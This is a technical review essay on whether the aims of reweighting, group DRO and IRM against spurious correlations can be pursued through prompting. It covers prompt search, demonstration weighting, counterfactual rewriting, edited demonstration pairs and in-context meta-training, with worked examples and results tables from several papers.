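Cotta and Maddison describe a guarantee that holds for training but not for a fixed model. Counterfactual data augmentation randomly changes the spurious feature in training examples, for instance by swapping one director's name for another's in a review. Given unlimited data and perfect rewriting, a model trained this way learns to give a review the same label whatever name appears in it.

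If the method is transferred by rewriting each query in the same way and giving the result to a fixed model, some incidental detail may still lead the model to label two versions of the same review differently. During training, a model is exposed to the full range of incidental variation in reviews and can learn to ignore the name throughout, whereas a fixed model is given only a few rewrites of one query. Cotta and Maddison therefore set a weaker goal, which allows the name to matter in individual cases as long as it makes no difference on average within specified groups.

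### Could attention carry out the training step?

Some researchers argue that a prompted model takes something like a training step while computing its answer. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that one layer of linear attention can reproduce a step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can implement gradient descent and ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. If real language models do this, the fourth step of the argument fails, at least for reweighting.

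To see why, suppose a small linear model predicts a label as β · x, the sum of each feature in x multiplied by a coefficient in β. One training step with example weights q_i goes as follows:

1. The weighted squared loss is ½ Σ q_i (y_i − β · x_i)².
2. Its gradient is −Σ q_i (y_i − β · x_i) x_i.
3. If the coefficients start at zero, β · x_i is zero for every example, and the gradient is −Σ q_i y_i x_i.
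4. A step of size η against the gradient gives β = η Σ q_i y_i x_i.
5. The prediction for a query x is therefore η Σ q_i y_i (x_i · x).

The prediction is the step size η times a sum over the demonstrations, where each term is the product of a weight q_i, a label y_i, and the match between the example and the query. Attention computes sums of this form by adding up a value from each demonstration in proportion to its match with the query. In linear attention, the match can be the product x_i · x. If the value from each demonstration is q_i y_i, the layer's output equals the prediction in step 5, up to the factor η. The language model does not need to store the coefficients β as parameters.

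Such a step could correct a shortcut. Suppose a prompt contains 16 reviews, 15 that fit the director shortcut and one that contradicts it. Each review is represented by two numbers. The first is 0.8 if the reviewer's opinion is positive and −0.8 if it is negative, and the second is 1 if the director's name appears and −1 if it doesn't. The label is 1 for positive and −1 for negative, and η is 1. The query is "Ruiz wastes a fine cast", which is negative but contains the name, so its two numbers are −0.8 and 1.

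| Demonstrations | Coefficient on opinion | Coefficient on name | Score for the query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterexample, equal weights | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.235 | Positive (wrong) |
| One counterexample, with half the total weight | 0.8 | 0 | −0.64 | Negative (right) |
| No counterexample, any weights | 0.8 | 1 | 0.36 | Positive (wrong) |

When the examples have equal weights, the name affects the answer more than the opinion does. When the counterexample has half the total weight, the coefficient on the name falls to zero and the answer is right, although the language model's own weights have not changed. In the last row, no choice of example weights can help, as is the case for 44% of random prompts.

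Reweighting might even work better with a single step than with long training. Zhai's group proved that example weights can stop mattering once a model fits all its examples, and one step from zero usually falls well short of fitting them all.

The formula does not specify where the weights q_i come from. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, explain this for gated linear attention, a family of designs that includes Mamba and RWKV. At each new item in the prompt, the layer multiplies what it has stored so far by a number called a gate, so the weight on a demonstration is the product of the gates of all the items after it. With 16 demonstrations followed by a query and every gate equal to 0.9, the last demonstration would have a weight of 0.9 and the first about 0.19.

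Li and colleagues prove that one such layer can carry out a weighted gradient step. But the layer computes the gates from the text using parameters learned in training, so the user doesn't choose the weights. To make a counterexample count more, a user could put it last and hope that the gates work as they do in this example. A user of an open-weights model could intervene in the attention directly, but that is no longer prompting.

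The gradient-descent account also gives much less support for using the other two methods through a prompt. Group DRO would need the model to track which demonstrations belong to which group, measure each group's loss and update the group weights over several steps. Stacked attention layers can provide several steps, but these constructions do not include the group operations. IRM has a more basic problem, because it would have to change the features x, and the internal step changes only the coefficients β. Von Oswald and colleagues extend their account to nonlinear tasks by having the model learn a linear rule on top of features from its earlier layers, but IRM would have to change those features too.

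### Do real language models work this way?

The evidence is strong for small models trained on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear functions of ten numbers, and its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent. They expect results from such simple models to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

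One plain step is also a poor way to learn many functions. Zhang and colleagues point out that it works only if the features have the same spread and are uncorrelated. Otherwise the model needs a correction, called a preconditioner, such as the division by a stored average in their one-layer model. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises another proof that the best single layer learns such a correction. The correction suits the inputs the model was trained on, but giving some demonstrations more weight changes the effective mix of inputs, so it might no longer fit.

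Larger models seem to use a better method than a single gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless linear functions of eight numbers, and its predictions matched ordinary least squares much more closely than they matched a single gradient step. This weakens the case for reweighting by prompt, because a rule that fits every demonstration exactly has no error on any of them, and changing the demonstrations' weights would not change the rule. When the labels were noisy, their models came closer to methods that leave some error on the demonstrations, so weights could still have an effect there.

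The main doubt is whether any of this applies to models trained on ordinary text. The constructions support the claim that some set of transformer weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. Shen and colleagues argue that this claim gives little support to the idea that the weights of real language models do the same. In the experiments supporting this equivalence, researchers trained the models on sequences of inputs and labels from the same family of tasks they tested, whereas language models learn to predict the next word of natural text.

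They also compared the construction of von Oswald's group with real models. In a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in two kinds of attention matrix to be zero, but far fewer of LLaMA's entries are even close to zero. It also requires a particular set of weights, but GPT-J, another language model, learned from prompts about equally well while its weights kept changing during a stretch of training.

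Shen and colleagues then compared LLaMA-7B's behavior when prompted with up to eight demonstrations and when separately fine-tuned on the same demonstrations for 200 passes. They looked at the ten most probable next tokens in each case. The prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same demonstrations in a different order. The fine-tuned model was also less accurate than the prompted one. On news classification, it scored 42% after training on eight examples and 69% after 512, and the latter score was comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

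These results are good evidence against the idea that prompting amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the idea that prompting performs a hidden training step on a small internal model, because the experimenters fine-tuned for two hundred passes through the examples rather than one step, and could not search every part of the network where such a step might take place. They did try training the parts of single layers that earlier work had suggested, and found a similar mismatch.

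Their argument from order is not decisive either. They reason that gradient descent ignores the order of the examples and prompted models don't, so the two can't be equivalent. That rules out an equally weighted step on the whole set, but not the kind of step that Li and colleagues describe, where an example's weight depends on what comes after it, so a new order can produce a new answer. A language model might therefore be taking a weighted step, but the weights would depend on position and on the text, and protecting a rare group requires weights that depend on the group.

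### What the argument rules out

Nobody can run reweighting, group DRO or IRM through a text interface, because the first three steps of the argument hold for any prompted model. This is true even if language models take internal training steps, as in the gradient-descent account, because pretraining has determined how they take them and the user cannot replace the objective.

Users could still pursue the aims of these methods without computing gradients, by choosing different demonstrations or comparing prompts by their worst-group accuracy. Finding out whether this works would require experiments, because the answer can't be deduced from the argument about training steps.

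Developers can also pursue these aims during pretraining. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study transformers pretrained on a mixture of easy and hard regression tasks. They prove that such a model can learn a new task from its prompt at the best possible rate, even for the worst test distribution within a set distance of the pretraining one. This is the kind of worst-case guarantee DRO aims for, but here it comes from pretraining, and the model needs no update when it receives the prompt.

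## The case that prompts can be made robust without training

A prompt can't change a model's parameters, but parameters are not the only thing a user could optimise. The model's answer also depends on the instruction, the demonstrations, the wording of the query and how much attention each part of the prompt gets. Group DRO looks for the parameters with the lowest loss in the worst group. A user can keep that criterion and apply it to prompts instead:

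choose the prompt v for which the lowest A_g(v) is as high as possible

Here A_g(v) is the accuracy in group g when the model receives prompt v. The user measures each candidate prompt's accuracy in each group on labelled examples and compares the prompts by their lowest group accuracy, without computing gradients. Suppose that, on the 1,000 film reviews in the director example, a plain instruction scores 97% in the two large groups and 60% in the two small ones. A longer instruction, which tells the model to judge only what the reviewer thought of the film, scores 92% in all four. The plain instruction has the higher average accuracy (95% against 92%), but the longer one has much higher worst-group accuracy (92% against 60%).

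Prompts even have an advantage over parameters here, because a one-paragraph instruction is too short to store the 50 examples that contradict the shortcut, whereas a large network can memorise them. If the instruction leads the model to follow the shortcut, the model will keep failing on those examples and the worst-group score will stay low. However, searching over prompts can only bring out abilities the model already has.

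### Searching for a prompt that survives a shift

Most automatic prompt searches resemble ordinary training because they keep the instruction with the best average score. In Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a popular method, a language model reads labelled examples, writes candidate instructions and tests them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, used GPT-3.5 and datasets from six tasks to check whether the winning instructions still work on other data. For each pair of datasets, they optimised one instruction on the first and another on the second, then compared both instructions on the second dataset.

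Some instructions transferred badly. One optimised on Yelp reviews scored 78.4% on reviews from Flipkart, an Indian shopping site, while one optimised on Flipkart reviews scored 85.1%. The largest gap was on DROP, a reading test. An instruction optimised on questions with numerical answers got an F1 score of 20.1 on questions whose answers are phrases, compared with 63.1 for one optimised on phrase questions. But instructions optimised on RTE lost only about 1 point on HANS, and on one set of common-sense questions the instruction from a different dataset did better. Differences in label frequencies and wording explained only part of this pattern.

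Li and colleagues propose a repair called Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO). It needs labelled examples from the original source and unlabelled inputs from the new one, which a company running a service could collect from its users' queries. It works as follows:

1. Split the labelled examples into several sets, and have the model write an instruction from each.
2. Use every instruction to label the new inputs. Give each input the most common label, and discard it if too few of the instructions agree.
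3. Mix the newly labelled inputs with the original examples in equal numbers, and run APE on the mixture.

The table shows scores on the new data. In the first three columns of results, several optimised instructions vote on each answer.

| Original data → new data | APE | GPO | APE with true labels for the new data | Instruction written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Flipkart reviews | 81.3 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 80.0 |
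| SocialIQA → OpenbookQA (common sense) | 74.8 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| DROP, numbers → phrases | 18.2 | 26.7 | 63.7 | 37.1 |

GPO recovered about half of the loss on Flipkart and most of it on OpenbookQA, though just giving APE the unlabelled OpenbookQA questions raised the score there to 79.2. On DROP, GPO did worse than the human-written instruction, probably because most of its labels were wrong. After the agreement filter, 94% of the labels for Flipkart and 84% of those for OpenbookQA were right, but fewer than 4% of those for DROP were. So GPO helps most when the model can already do the new task fairly well. The filter also can't catch a mistake that all the instructions share. If every instruction leads the model to follow the director's name, the model will give the same wrong label each time, and the filter will keep it.

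GPO prepares for one new source that the user has already seen, whereas DRO prepares for the worst of many possible distributions. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, comes closer to the original. The method extends an earlier prompt search, InstructZero, and one round goes roughly like this:

1. Pick a list of ten numbers and feed a transformed version of it to Vicuna, an open model, along with five examples of a task. Vicuna turns this into an instruction in words.
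2. Give the instruction to ChatGPT and measure its accuracy on 20 validation examples.
3. Update a statistical model that predicts, for each task, how accurate other lists of numbers would be and how uncertain each prediction is.
4. Find the mix of tasks, within a fixed distance of a reference mix, on which the predicted accuracy is lowest. Next, try the list that should do best on that mix.

The user needs labelled examples and many calls to ChatGPT, but no access to its internals. The last step is a real DRO objective, but it reweights whole tasks, such as translation and debugging, rather than groups within one task. It also covers only two tasks at a time and only small changes to their weights. For example, if an instruction scored 90% on one task and 60% on the other, with equal weights, the average would be 75%. If the worst allowed shift moved a tenth of the total weight to the harder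 task, the average would fall only to 72%.

The abstract greatly overstates the results. It reports a rise from 61.3% to 85–90% on making text more formal, and a gain of about 25 points on debugging code under distribution shift. In the paper's per-task results, formality rises from 63% to 68% and debugging from 50% to 60%. The larger figures appear only in ablation tables where most of the comparison entries are blank.

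Across all 32 tasks, average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.6%. The robust version did better on 18 tasks, tied on 8 and did worse on 6. Translation accuracy rose by 11 points on average, while accuracy at finding antonyms fell by 11 points. The overall gain is respectable for a prompt search but isn't much evidence of worst-case robustness. Of the six tasks on which plain InstructZero scored below 40%, three improved and three declined, and both methods had the same lowest score on any task, 15%.

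### Are worst-group gains from prompts real?

Neither of these papers measured accuracy in the worst group within a task, but Marchenko and Somov (2026) did in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They ran several prompt optimisers, including GPO, with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They compared the resulting prompts with the starting instruction and with small edits to it that changed only how strict it was. For each group, they averaged the accuracies on the two labels, so a prompt could not score higher just by answering "toxic" more often.

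On CivilComments, a set of online comments grouped by the identity they mention, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's score by 1.9 points. But choosing the best of 36 would produce an apparent gain of 2.7 points on average even if none of the prompts was better than the original. This is because each measured score contains random error, and picking the highest score favors prompts whose error happens to be positive. For example, if the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 36 equally good prompts would appear to gain about 2.1 points.

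The results were better on toxic comments in six languages. One prompt raised the score for Amharic, initially the weakest language, by 6.1 points, more than a change in strictness could achieve. The worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points because German's score fell slightly and became the lowest. The best gain on MultiNLI was also larger than chance would produce. So the right wording can help a weak group, and the worst-group score can understate the improvement.

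However, the gains did not carry over to other models. With Gemma, four prompts significantly improved results on the group that had been worst, but none of them did so with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. The prompt from APE made both models significantly worse on that group. Stronger models exist and may depend less on exact wording, but on this evidence, a user has to repeat the search, or at least the test, whenever the model changes. Labels are harder to get than computation, since Marchenko and Somov spent less than $90 on model queries for the whole project. Even with 200 to 250 test examples for each label in each group, their best result on CivilComments was indistinguishable from chance.

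### Weighting demonstrations inside the model

Repeating a demonstration in the prompt is a poor way to give it more weight. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial*, instead apply the weights where the model combines information from different parts of the prompt. In an attention layer, the model compares a vector for the query with a "key" vector for each earlier token. It turns the resulting match scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. One version of the method multiplies demonstration i's share by a chosen weight w_i and rescales:

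new share of i = w_i × old share of i / Σ (w_j × old share of j)

If 16 demonstrations start with equal shares of attention, a weight of 15 on the only counterexample would give it half of the total. The experiments allowed only weights of 0.8, 1 or 1.2. A weight of 1.2 on the counterexample and 0.8 on the rest raises its share from 6% to 9%, but in the earlier calculation with 16 film reviews, the counterexample needed a share of more than 18% to correct the answer. A language model applies these weights in every layer, so the total effect could be larger than this suggests.

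The other version multiplies the keys by 0.9, 1 or 1.1. This adds weight less directly, because it scales the match score before the model turns scores into shares of attention. A weight of 1.1 changes a score of 5 to 5.5, which increases attention to that token by about 65% relative to an unchanged one. But it changes −5 to −5.5, which reduces attention by about 39%.

To choose the weights, the program hides one demonstration's label, has the model predict it from the rest of the prompt, and repeats this for every demonstration. The score for a set of weights is the average log probability of the correct labels. With three possible weights for each of 16 demonstrations, trying every combination would mean testing 43 million sets. The program instead uses a beam search with a beam size of 1, which sets one weight at a time and keeps the best value before moving to the next. This takes 48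 tests of 16 predictions each.

Yang and colleagues tested five models on eight classification tasks, with 100 random draws of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, scaling the keys raised the 13-billion-weight model's average accuracy from 73.0% to 77.3%, and scaling the shares raised it to 74.7%. Smaller models gained more. On the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, scaling the keys raised the largest model's accuracy from 61.9% to 77.2%.

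The method needs no training and no labels beyond those in the prompt, but it needs access to the model's internals. The keys and attention shares exist only while the model is running, and users can't change them through a text interface. Someone who has downloaded the model can change them by editing the program that runs it.

These experiments did not include a distribution shift, and the way the program chooses weights may be a problem under one. If 15 of 16 demonstrations fit a shortcut, weights that make the model follow the shortcut will predict 15 of the 16 hidden labels correctly. The search could therefore reduce the weight on the one demonstration that contradicts the shortcut, even though reweighting is usually meant to protect rare groups. Scoring the weights by the worst group instead of the average would bring the method closer to group DRO, but with one counterexample in the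 prompt, that group's score would depend on a single prediction.

### Removing the spurious feature from the query

A prompt can't retrain the model's representation, as IRM does, but the user can change the text so that the spurious feature no longer tells the model anything. Cotta and Maddison do this with a method they call out-of-context prompting. Suppose the task is to decide whether a short biography describes a nurse or a surgeon, and the model relies too much on gender. The steps are:

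1. Ask the model for a first guess at the occupation.
2. Ask it to rewrite the biography so that nobody could tell the person's gender, but so that it still reads as the biography of someone with that occupation.
3. Pick "male" or "female" at random, and ask the model to work that gender into the text.
4. Ask the model for the occupation again, using the new text.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and take the majority answer.

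If the rewriting works, the gender in the final text is random and has no connection with the real person's.

For fixed models, Cotta and Maddison aim for a weaker kind of invariance, which they call stratified invariance. Suppose 100 biographies of surgeons were each written once about a man and once about a woman. If the model calls 90 of the male versions "surgeon", it must also call 90 of the female versions "surgeon", though not necessarily the same 90. The same requirement applies separately to nurses. In symbols, P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) must be the same for every value z of the spurious feature, where Ŷ(z) is the prediction when the feature has the value z, and S is the information that divides people into strata, here their occupation. The finer the strata, the closer this comes to a guarantee for each individual.

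The method comes with a proof, which rests on some demanding assumptions:

- The user can name the spurious feature and list its possible values.
- The text, together with S, reveals the feature's value, so the model can find every trace of it.
- The model can write what the text would have said if the feature had been different. Cotta and Maddison call this their strongest assumption, because training data rarely contain both versions of a text.
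- S is available. If the model has to guess it, as in step 1, the guarantee holds only for the guessed strata.

Measuring the result also requires assuming that, within each stratum, the feature's value is unrelated to how the model would have answered under each possible value.

They tested the method on five sets of classification tasks and a sixth set of artificial ones. They measured bias as the largest difference, within any stratum, in how often the model gives a certain answer for two values of the feature. The table shows this difference in percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, the most capable model in the main comparison. The middle column shows the results with an added instruction to think about how to avoid bias and stereotypes.

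| Task and spurious feature | Standard prompt | With instruction | Feature replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol abuse in clinical notes: employment | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Yes-or-no decisions about people: race | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| The same decisions: gender | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| The same decisions: age | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Toxic comments: gender | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Toxic comments: race | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Toxic comments: religion | 18 | 20 | 10 |
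| Nurse or surgeon: gender | 10 | 21 | 8 |
| Helpful product reviews: sentiment | 22 | 10 | 3 |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much individually. With 200 examples per task, some comparisons have only 50 texts for each value of the feature, which gives a standard error of about 6 points when the rates are near 10%. The overall pattern is more convincing, since across the three models the method reduced bias in 23 of 27 cases, left it unchanged in 2 and increased it in 2. The instruction about stereotypes reduced it in 14. The method lowered the F1 score by no more than 0.05 on average, and by 0.10 at worst, on toxic comments.

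The sixth set tested whether irrelevant details leak into an answer, as when a model suggests eucalyptus as a favorite food for someone who likes koalas. Here the researchers knew everything that had gone into each text, so they could check whether the same person got the same answer regardless of the irrelevant detail. Finer strata generally made the answers match more often, but never every time.

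Cotta and Maddison measured invariance, not accuracy on data where the shortcut fails. Higher invariance should come with higher accuracy on such data when the feature is irrelevant. Unlike with IRM, the user needs no labelled data but must already know which feature to remove. That is realistic for gender or a director's name, but much less so for a punctuation habit that nobody has noticed.

### Choosing and editing demonstrations

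A user can write demonstrations that make most spurious features useless for predicting the label, even without knowing which features are spurious. In *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) used pairs of texts in which a person had changed as few words as possible to reverse the label. For example, "Ruiz directs with wit" might become "Ruiz directs without wit". The director's name and everything else the editor left alone then appear in both a positive and a negative review.

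This has the same effect as balancing the groups. In the earlier prompt, all four positive reviews mentioned the director and none of the four negative ones did. Adding an edited copy of each review puts four in each of the four groups, even if the editor never noticed the pattern.

Fan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 demonstrations from IMDb film reviews and tested it on other reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent with 12 demonstrations.

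| How the demonstrations were chosen | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.6 | 91.0 | 85.4 |
| Most similar to the query | 96.3 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| Edited pairs, at random | 95.4 | 94.4 | 90.8 |

The edited pairs made no real difference on IMDb but improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points on the other sites. Choosing the demonstrations most similar to each query slightly improved accuracy on IMDb but lowered it elsewhere. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, edited pairs added about 2 points under shift, which is within the sampling error for 500 test examples. The experiment did not plant a known shortcut, so it is only indirect evidence that the pairs stop a model from using one. The main drawback is the editing, but a dozen careful edits take an afternoon, while editing thousands of training examples would be a large project.

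Similarity can be a better guide for choosing prompt examples if it depends on an image's class rather than its source. In *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) worked with medical images from different hospitals and other sources. They trained a separate image encoder to give similar features to images of the same class, even from different sources, and different features to images of different classes. For each query, they retrieved the labelled images with the closest features and put them in the prompt of Google's Gemini.

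When the retrained encoder chose a single demonstration, Gemini detected tumors in tissue from an unfamiliar hospital with 62.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 59.9% when an ordinary encoder chose the demonstration, 53.9% with a random one and 54.2% with none. On skin diseases, the retrained encoder raised accuracy from 32.6% without demonstrations to 40.9%, while the ordinary encoder lowered it to 28.7%. The gains on the two sets of chest images were about 1 point or less.

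Of these methods, this one comes closest to invariant training, mainly because its encoder is trained that way. Gemini's weights stay fixed, but training the encoder requires gradients and labelled images from several sources. A fine-tuned encoder could also achieve much of the performance without Gemini. When Zhou and colleagues trained one to classify the images directly, Gemini with retrieved demonstrations beat it by 1.4 to 6.4 points, even after they chose the best number of demonstrations for Gemini on each dataset.

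Searching for good demonstrations also takes a lot of computation, because there are so many possible combinations. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by drawing random sets of demonstrations and training small models to judge whether a set will work for a given query. On five classification datasets, this was up to 23 times faster than other learned methods and somewhat more accurate. But training the judges takes many trials on labelled queries, and the paper reports gains in average accuracy, which don't show whether rare groups benefit.

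### Rewriting queries to resemble the examples

If the queries differ from the demonstrations mainly in style, the user can rewrite them to match. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 16 unlabelled texts from the original source and had it rewrite each query four times in the style of those texts. A second model then classified the original query and the four rewrites, and the program averaged the five predictions or took a vote.

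Rewriting helped small fine-tuned classifiers. Averaged over shifted tests of sentiment, toxicity and news topics, accuracy rose by 4.5 points for BERT and 2.7 for T5. It fell by 0.7 points for Falcon-7B, the only prompted model in the experiment. The Falcon result matters most here, but Falcon was a very weak test case. It scored 26% on a news task with four possible answers, about the same as guessing, so it had little ability for rewriting to improve. The experiment doesn't show whether rewriting would help a good prompted model.

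The benefit may be smaller for several reasons. Pretraining has already exposed a strong model to many styles, so a change of style may not hurt its performance much. Rewriting can also alter the meaning of a query, especially since the prompt allowed the rewriting model to change details. If all the style examples share a spurious feature, the rewriting model might copy it into the query. The extra computation is less of a concern, since rewriting only the queries on which BERT had low confidence kept most of the gain on sentiment and toxicity.

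### What the user has to supply

These methods remove the need to train the main model, but each needs something else in return.

| Method | Labelled data | Must the user know the spurious feature? | Access to the main model | Model calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts by worst group | Enough to measure every group | Yes, to define the groups | Text | 1, after the search |
| GPO | From the original source only | No, but it needs inputs from the new source | Text | 1, or one per voting prompt |
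| Weighting demonstrations | Only the demonstrations | No | Internals | 1, after the search |
| Replacing the feature at random | None | Yes | Text | About 10 with three rounds |
| Edited pairs | A few, edited by hand | No | Text | 1 |
| Invariant retrieval | From several sources, to train the encoder | No | Text and images | 1, plus the encoder |
| Rewriting queries | Only the demonstrations | No | Text | 9 with four rewrites |

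Most of these requirements also made the training methods hard to use, which is a fair criticism of both approaches but not a reason to prefer training. The two approaches should be compared for users who have the same data. Users who can reach the model only through text can use several of these prompting methods but not group DRO.

The evidence is weaker for users who could also train a model. None of these experiments compares a prompt-based method with reweighting, group DRO or IRM on the same model and data, and most of the results, apart from the tests of prompt search, come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Edited pairs seem the best method to test next, because they need only a text interface and a few examples, and can balance features that nobody has identified. A researcher could plant a shortcut in the original reviews, put the edited pairs in the prompt of a current model,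 and fine-tune a copy of that model on the same pairs.

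## The case that robustness must be trained in before prompting

How a model responds to a prompt depends on its training. Given the same eight reviews and query, one model may base its answer on the director's name and another on the reviewer's opinion. Some researchers therefore argue that methods such as reweighting, DRO and IRM should be applied before prompting, during the meta-training that teaches a model to learn from its context.

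A training example in ordinary fine-tuning is one review with its label, whereas in meta-training it is a whole context C, a query x and the query's correct label y. The developer chooses θ to minimise the average of ℓ(f(x; C, θ), y) over many such examples. The developer therefore has what the three methods need, including adjustable weights, gradients and labelled queries, and can give more weight to queries from rare groups or sort the contexts by environment. Users then get a model that treats its demonstrations differently, without training anything themselves.

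### Treating the context as the environment

A context can tell a model about its environment even without labels. "It doesn't run" is ambiguous on its own, but twenty unlabelled mascara reviews before it would make the meaning clear. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, built a training method on this idea and tested it on images. They call it in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), and one training step works as follows:

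1. Pick a training environment at random, such as one person's handwriting.
2. Draw a series of examples from it and put their inputs in a sequence.
3. Have the model predict each label from that input and the inputs before it. The context contains no labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total loss.

After training, inputs from a new environment arrive one at a time, and each one joins the context for the next.

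IRM discards features whose relation to the label changes between environments, whereas ICRM gives the model information that may explain the change. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = αx₁ + βμ₂ + noise, where μ₂ is the average of x₂ in the current environment. A model that receives only x₁ and x₂ will use x₂ as a stand-in for its average. If x₁ and x₂ are correlated, this also distorts the coefficient on x₁, which causes errors in new environments. A model that also receives the averages can learn α and β, which are the same in every environment. The derivation assumes that the model is given these averages, but in practice it must infer them from the context.

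Their "zoom-in" theorem says that as the context grows, the model's loss approaches that of the best predictor for the current environment:

H(Y | X, C_t) → H(Y | X, E)

Here H is the lowest possible average log loss given the information after the bar, C_t is a context of t inputs, and E is the environment. With no context, the model behaves like ERM on all the environments pooled together. Adding context improves on this whenever the environment provides information about the label that the input alone does not.

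The theorem assumes that the context comes from one of the training environments, and that some function of the query and a long enough context can recover everything about the environment that matters for the query. The second assumption is demanding because it fails if, for example, two sites have identical reviews but only one labels lukewarm reviews as negative. The model then cannot identify the site from unlabelled reviews, however many it sees.

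Another of their theorems covers new environments, where the inputs with each label form a bell-shaped cluster that can move. Suppose positive inputs average 2 and negative ones average −2 in training, while the unlabelled inputs in the new environment cluster around 5 and 1. Labelling the upper cluster positive gives an arrangement closer to the training environment than to its mirror image, in which the labels are swapped. By the theorem, some in-context algorithm makes the best possible predictions whenever the closer arrangement is the true one. But if the positive inputs were the ones around 1, the unlabelled inputs would look the same, and the algorithm would get nearly every label wrong. Unlabelled context therefore can't reveal that a shortcut has reversed.

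The table shows average accuracy in percent on environments not seen in training. ICRM-Mix is a version trained on sequences that mix examples from different environments.

| Dataset | What defines an environment | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 inputs | ICRM-Mix, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Rotated MNIST (digits) | Angle | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
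| Camelyon17 (tumors) | Hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C (objects) | Type of image damage | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

The first two rows fit the theory. On handwriting, ICRM was no more accurate than ERM without context, but it was 8.5 points more accurate when given 100 characters by the same writer. Most of that gain came from the first 25 characters. Accuracy for the worst writer rose from 59.0% with ERM to 70.6% with ICRM.

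Recognising the environment can't explain the gain in the last two rows, because ICRM was already far ahead there with no context, and mixing the environments in training did no harm. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on sequences gave the model better image features. The architecture alone does not explain the gain either, because the same transformer trained without context scored only 50.1% on Camelyon17.

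### Training a model to ignore a shortcut in its demonstrations

ICRM's context and query always come from the same environment. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case, in which the demonstrations contain a shortcut that fails on the query. They trained an 80-million-parameter transformer on 2 million sequences made from Waterbirds. Each sequence had 512 labelled images, with 10% of each kind of bird on the unexpected background. They represented each image as 768 numbers computed by DINOv2, an existing image model.

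The first experiment used plain training, in which the model predicts each label from the examples before it. The model learned to ignore the context, and its worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with 4 examples and 84.8% with 512. Because the task was the same in every sequence, the model could store a rule for recognising waterbirds in its weights and predict labels without using the examples. The queries also had the same mix of backgrounds as the context, so training did not discourage the model from using the background.

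Harutyunyan and colleagues fixed the first problem by shuffling the 768 numbers, using the same shuffle for every image in a sequence and a new one for each sequence. A number that helps identify waterbirds might be in position 5 in one sequence and position 600 in the next, so the model has to work out from the labelled examples what each position means.

For the second problem, they added an extra query after every example and trained the model only on its answers to these queries. They drew the queries equally from the four groups, while the examples kept their unequal mix. Predicting from the background therefore works on the examples but raises the loss on the queries. The rest of the sequence can't attend to the queries, so one pass gives 512 separate predictions, each from a context of a different length.

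Balancing the queries is a form of reweighting, so it too can stop helping once a model has memorised its training images. Harutyunyan and colleagues made a harder version of Waterbirds by adding a strong background signal to the numbers that represent each image. Without shuffling, worst-group accuracy with 512 examples was 82.1% with balanced queries and 82.0% with plain training. With shuffling, which makes memorisation much harder, balanced queries raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 90.2%.

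The results on CelebA, the celebrity photo dataset, show most clearly that the model needs both changes. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent by number of examples. Blond men, the rarest group, make up 5% of the examples.

| Method | 4 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain in-context training | 24.9 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 26.2 |
| Shuffling only | 20.7 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Balanced queries only | 25.8 | 25.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
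| Both | 26.9 | 37.3 | 54.7 | 68.5 |
| Both, with each example's group in the context | 26.7 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 69.6 |
| Classifier trained with ERM | 30.7 | 30.8 | 38.6 | 49.9 |
| Classifier trained with group DRO | 35.3 | 37.5 | 54.6 | 61.5 |

The transformer with both changes beat group DRO by 7 points with 512 examples, but with 128 or fewer it had no real advantage unless it also received the group labels.

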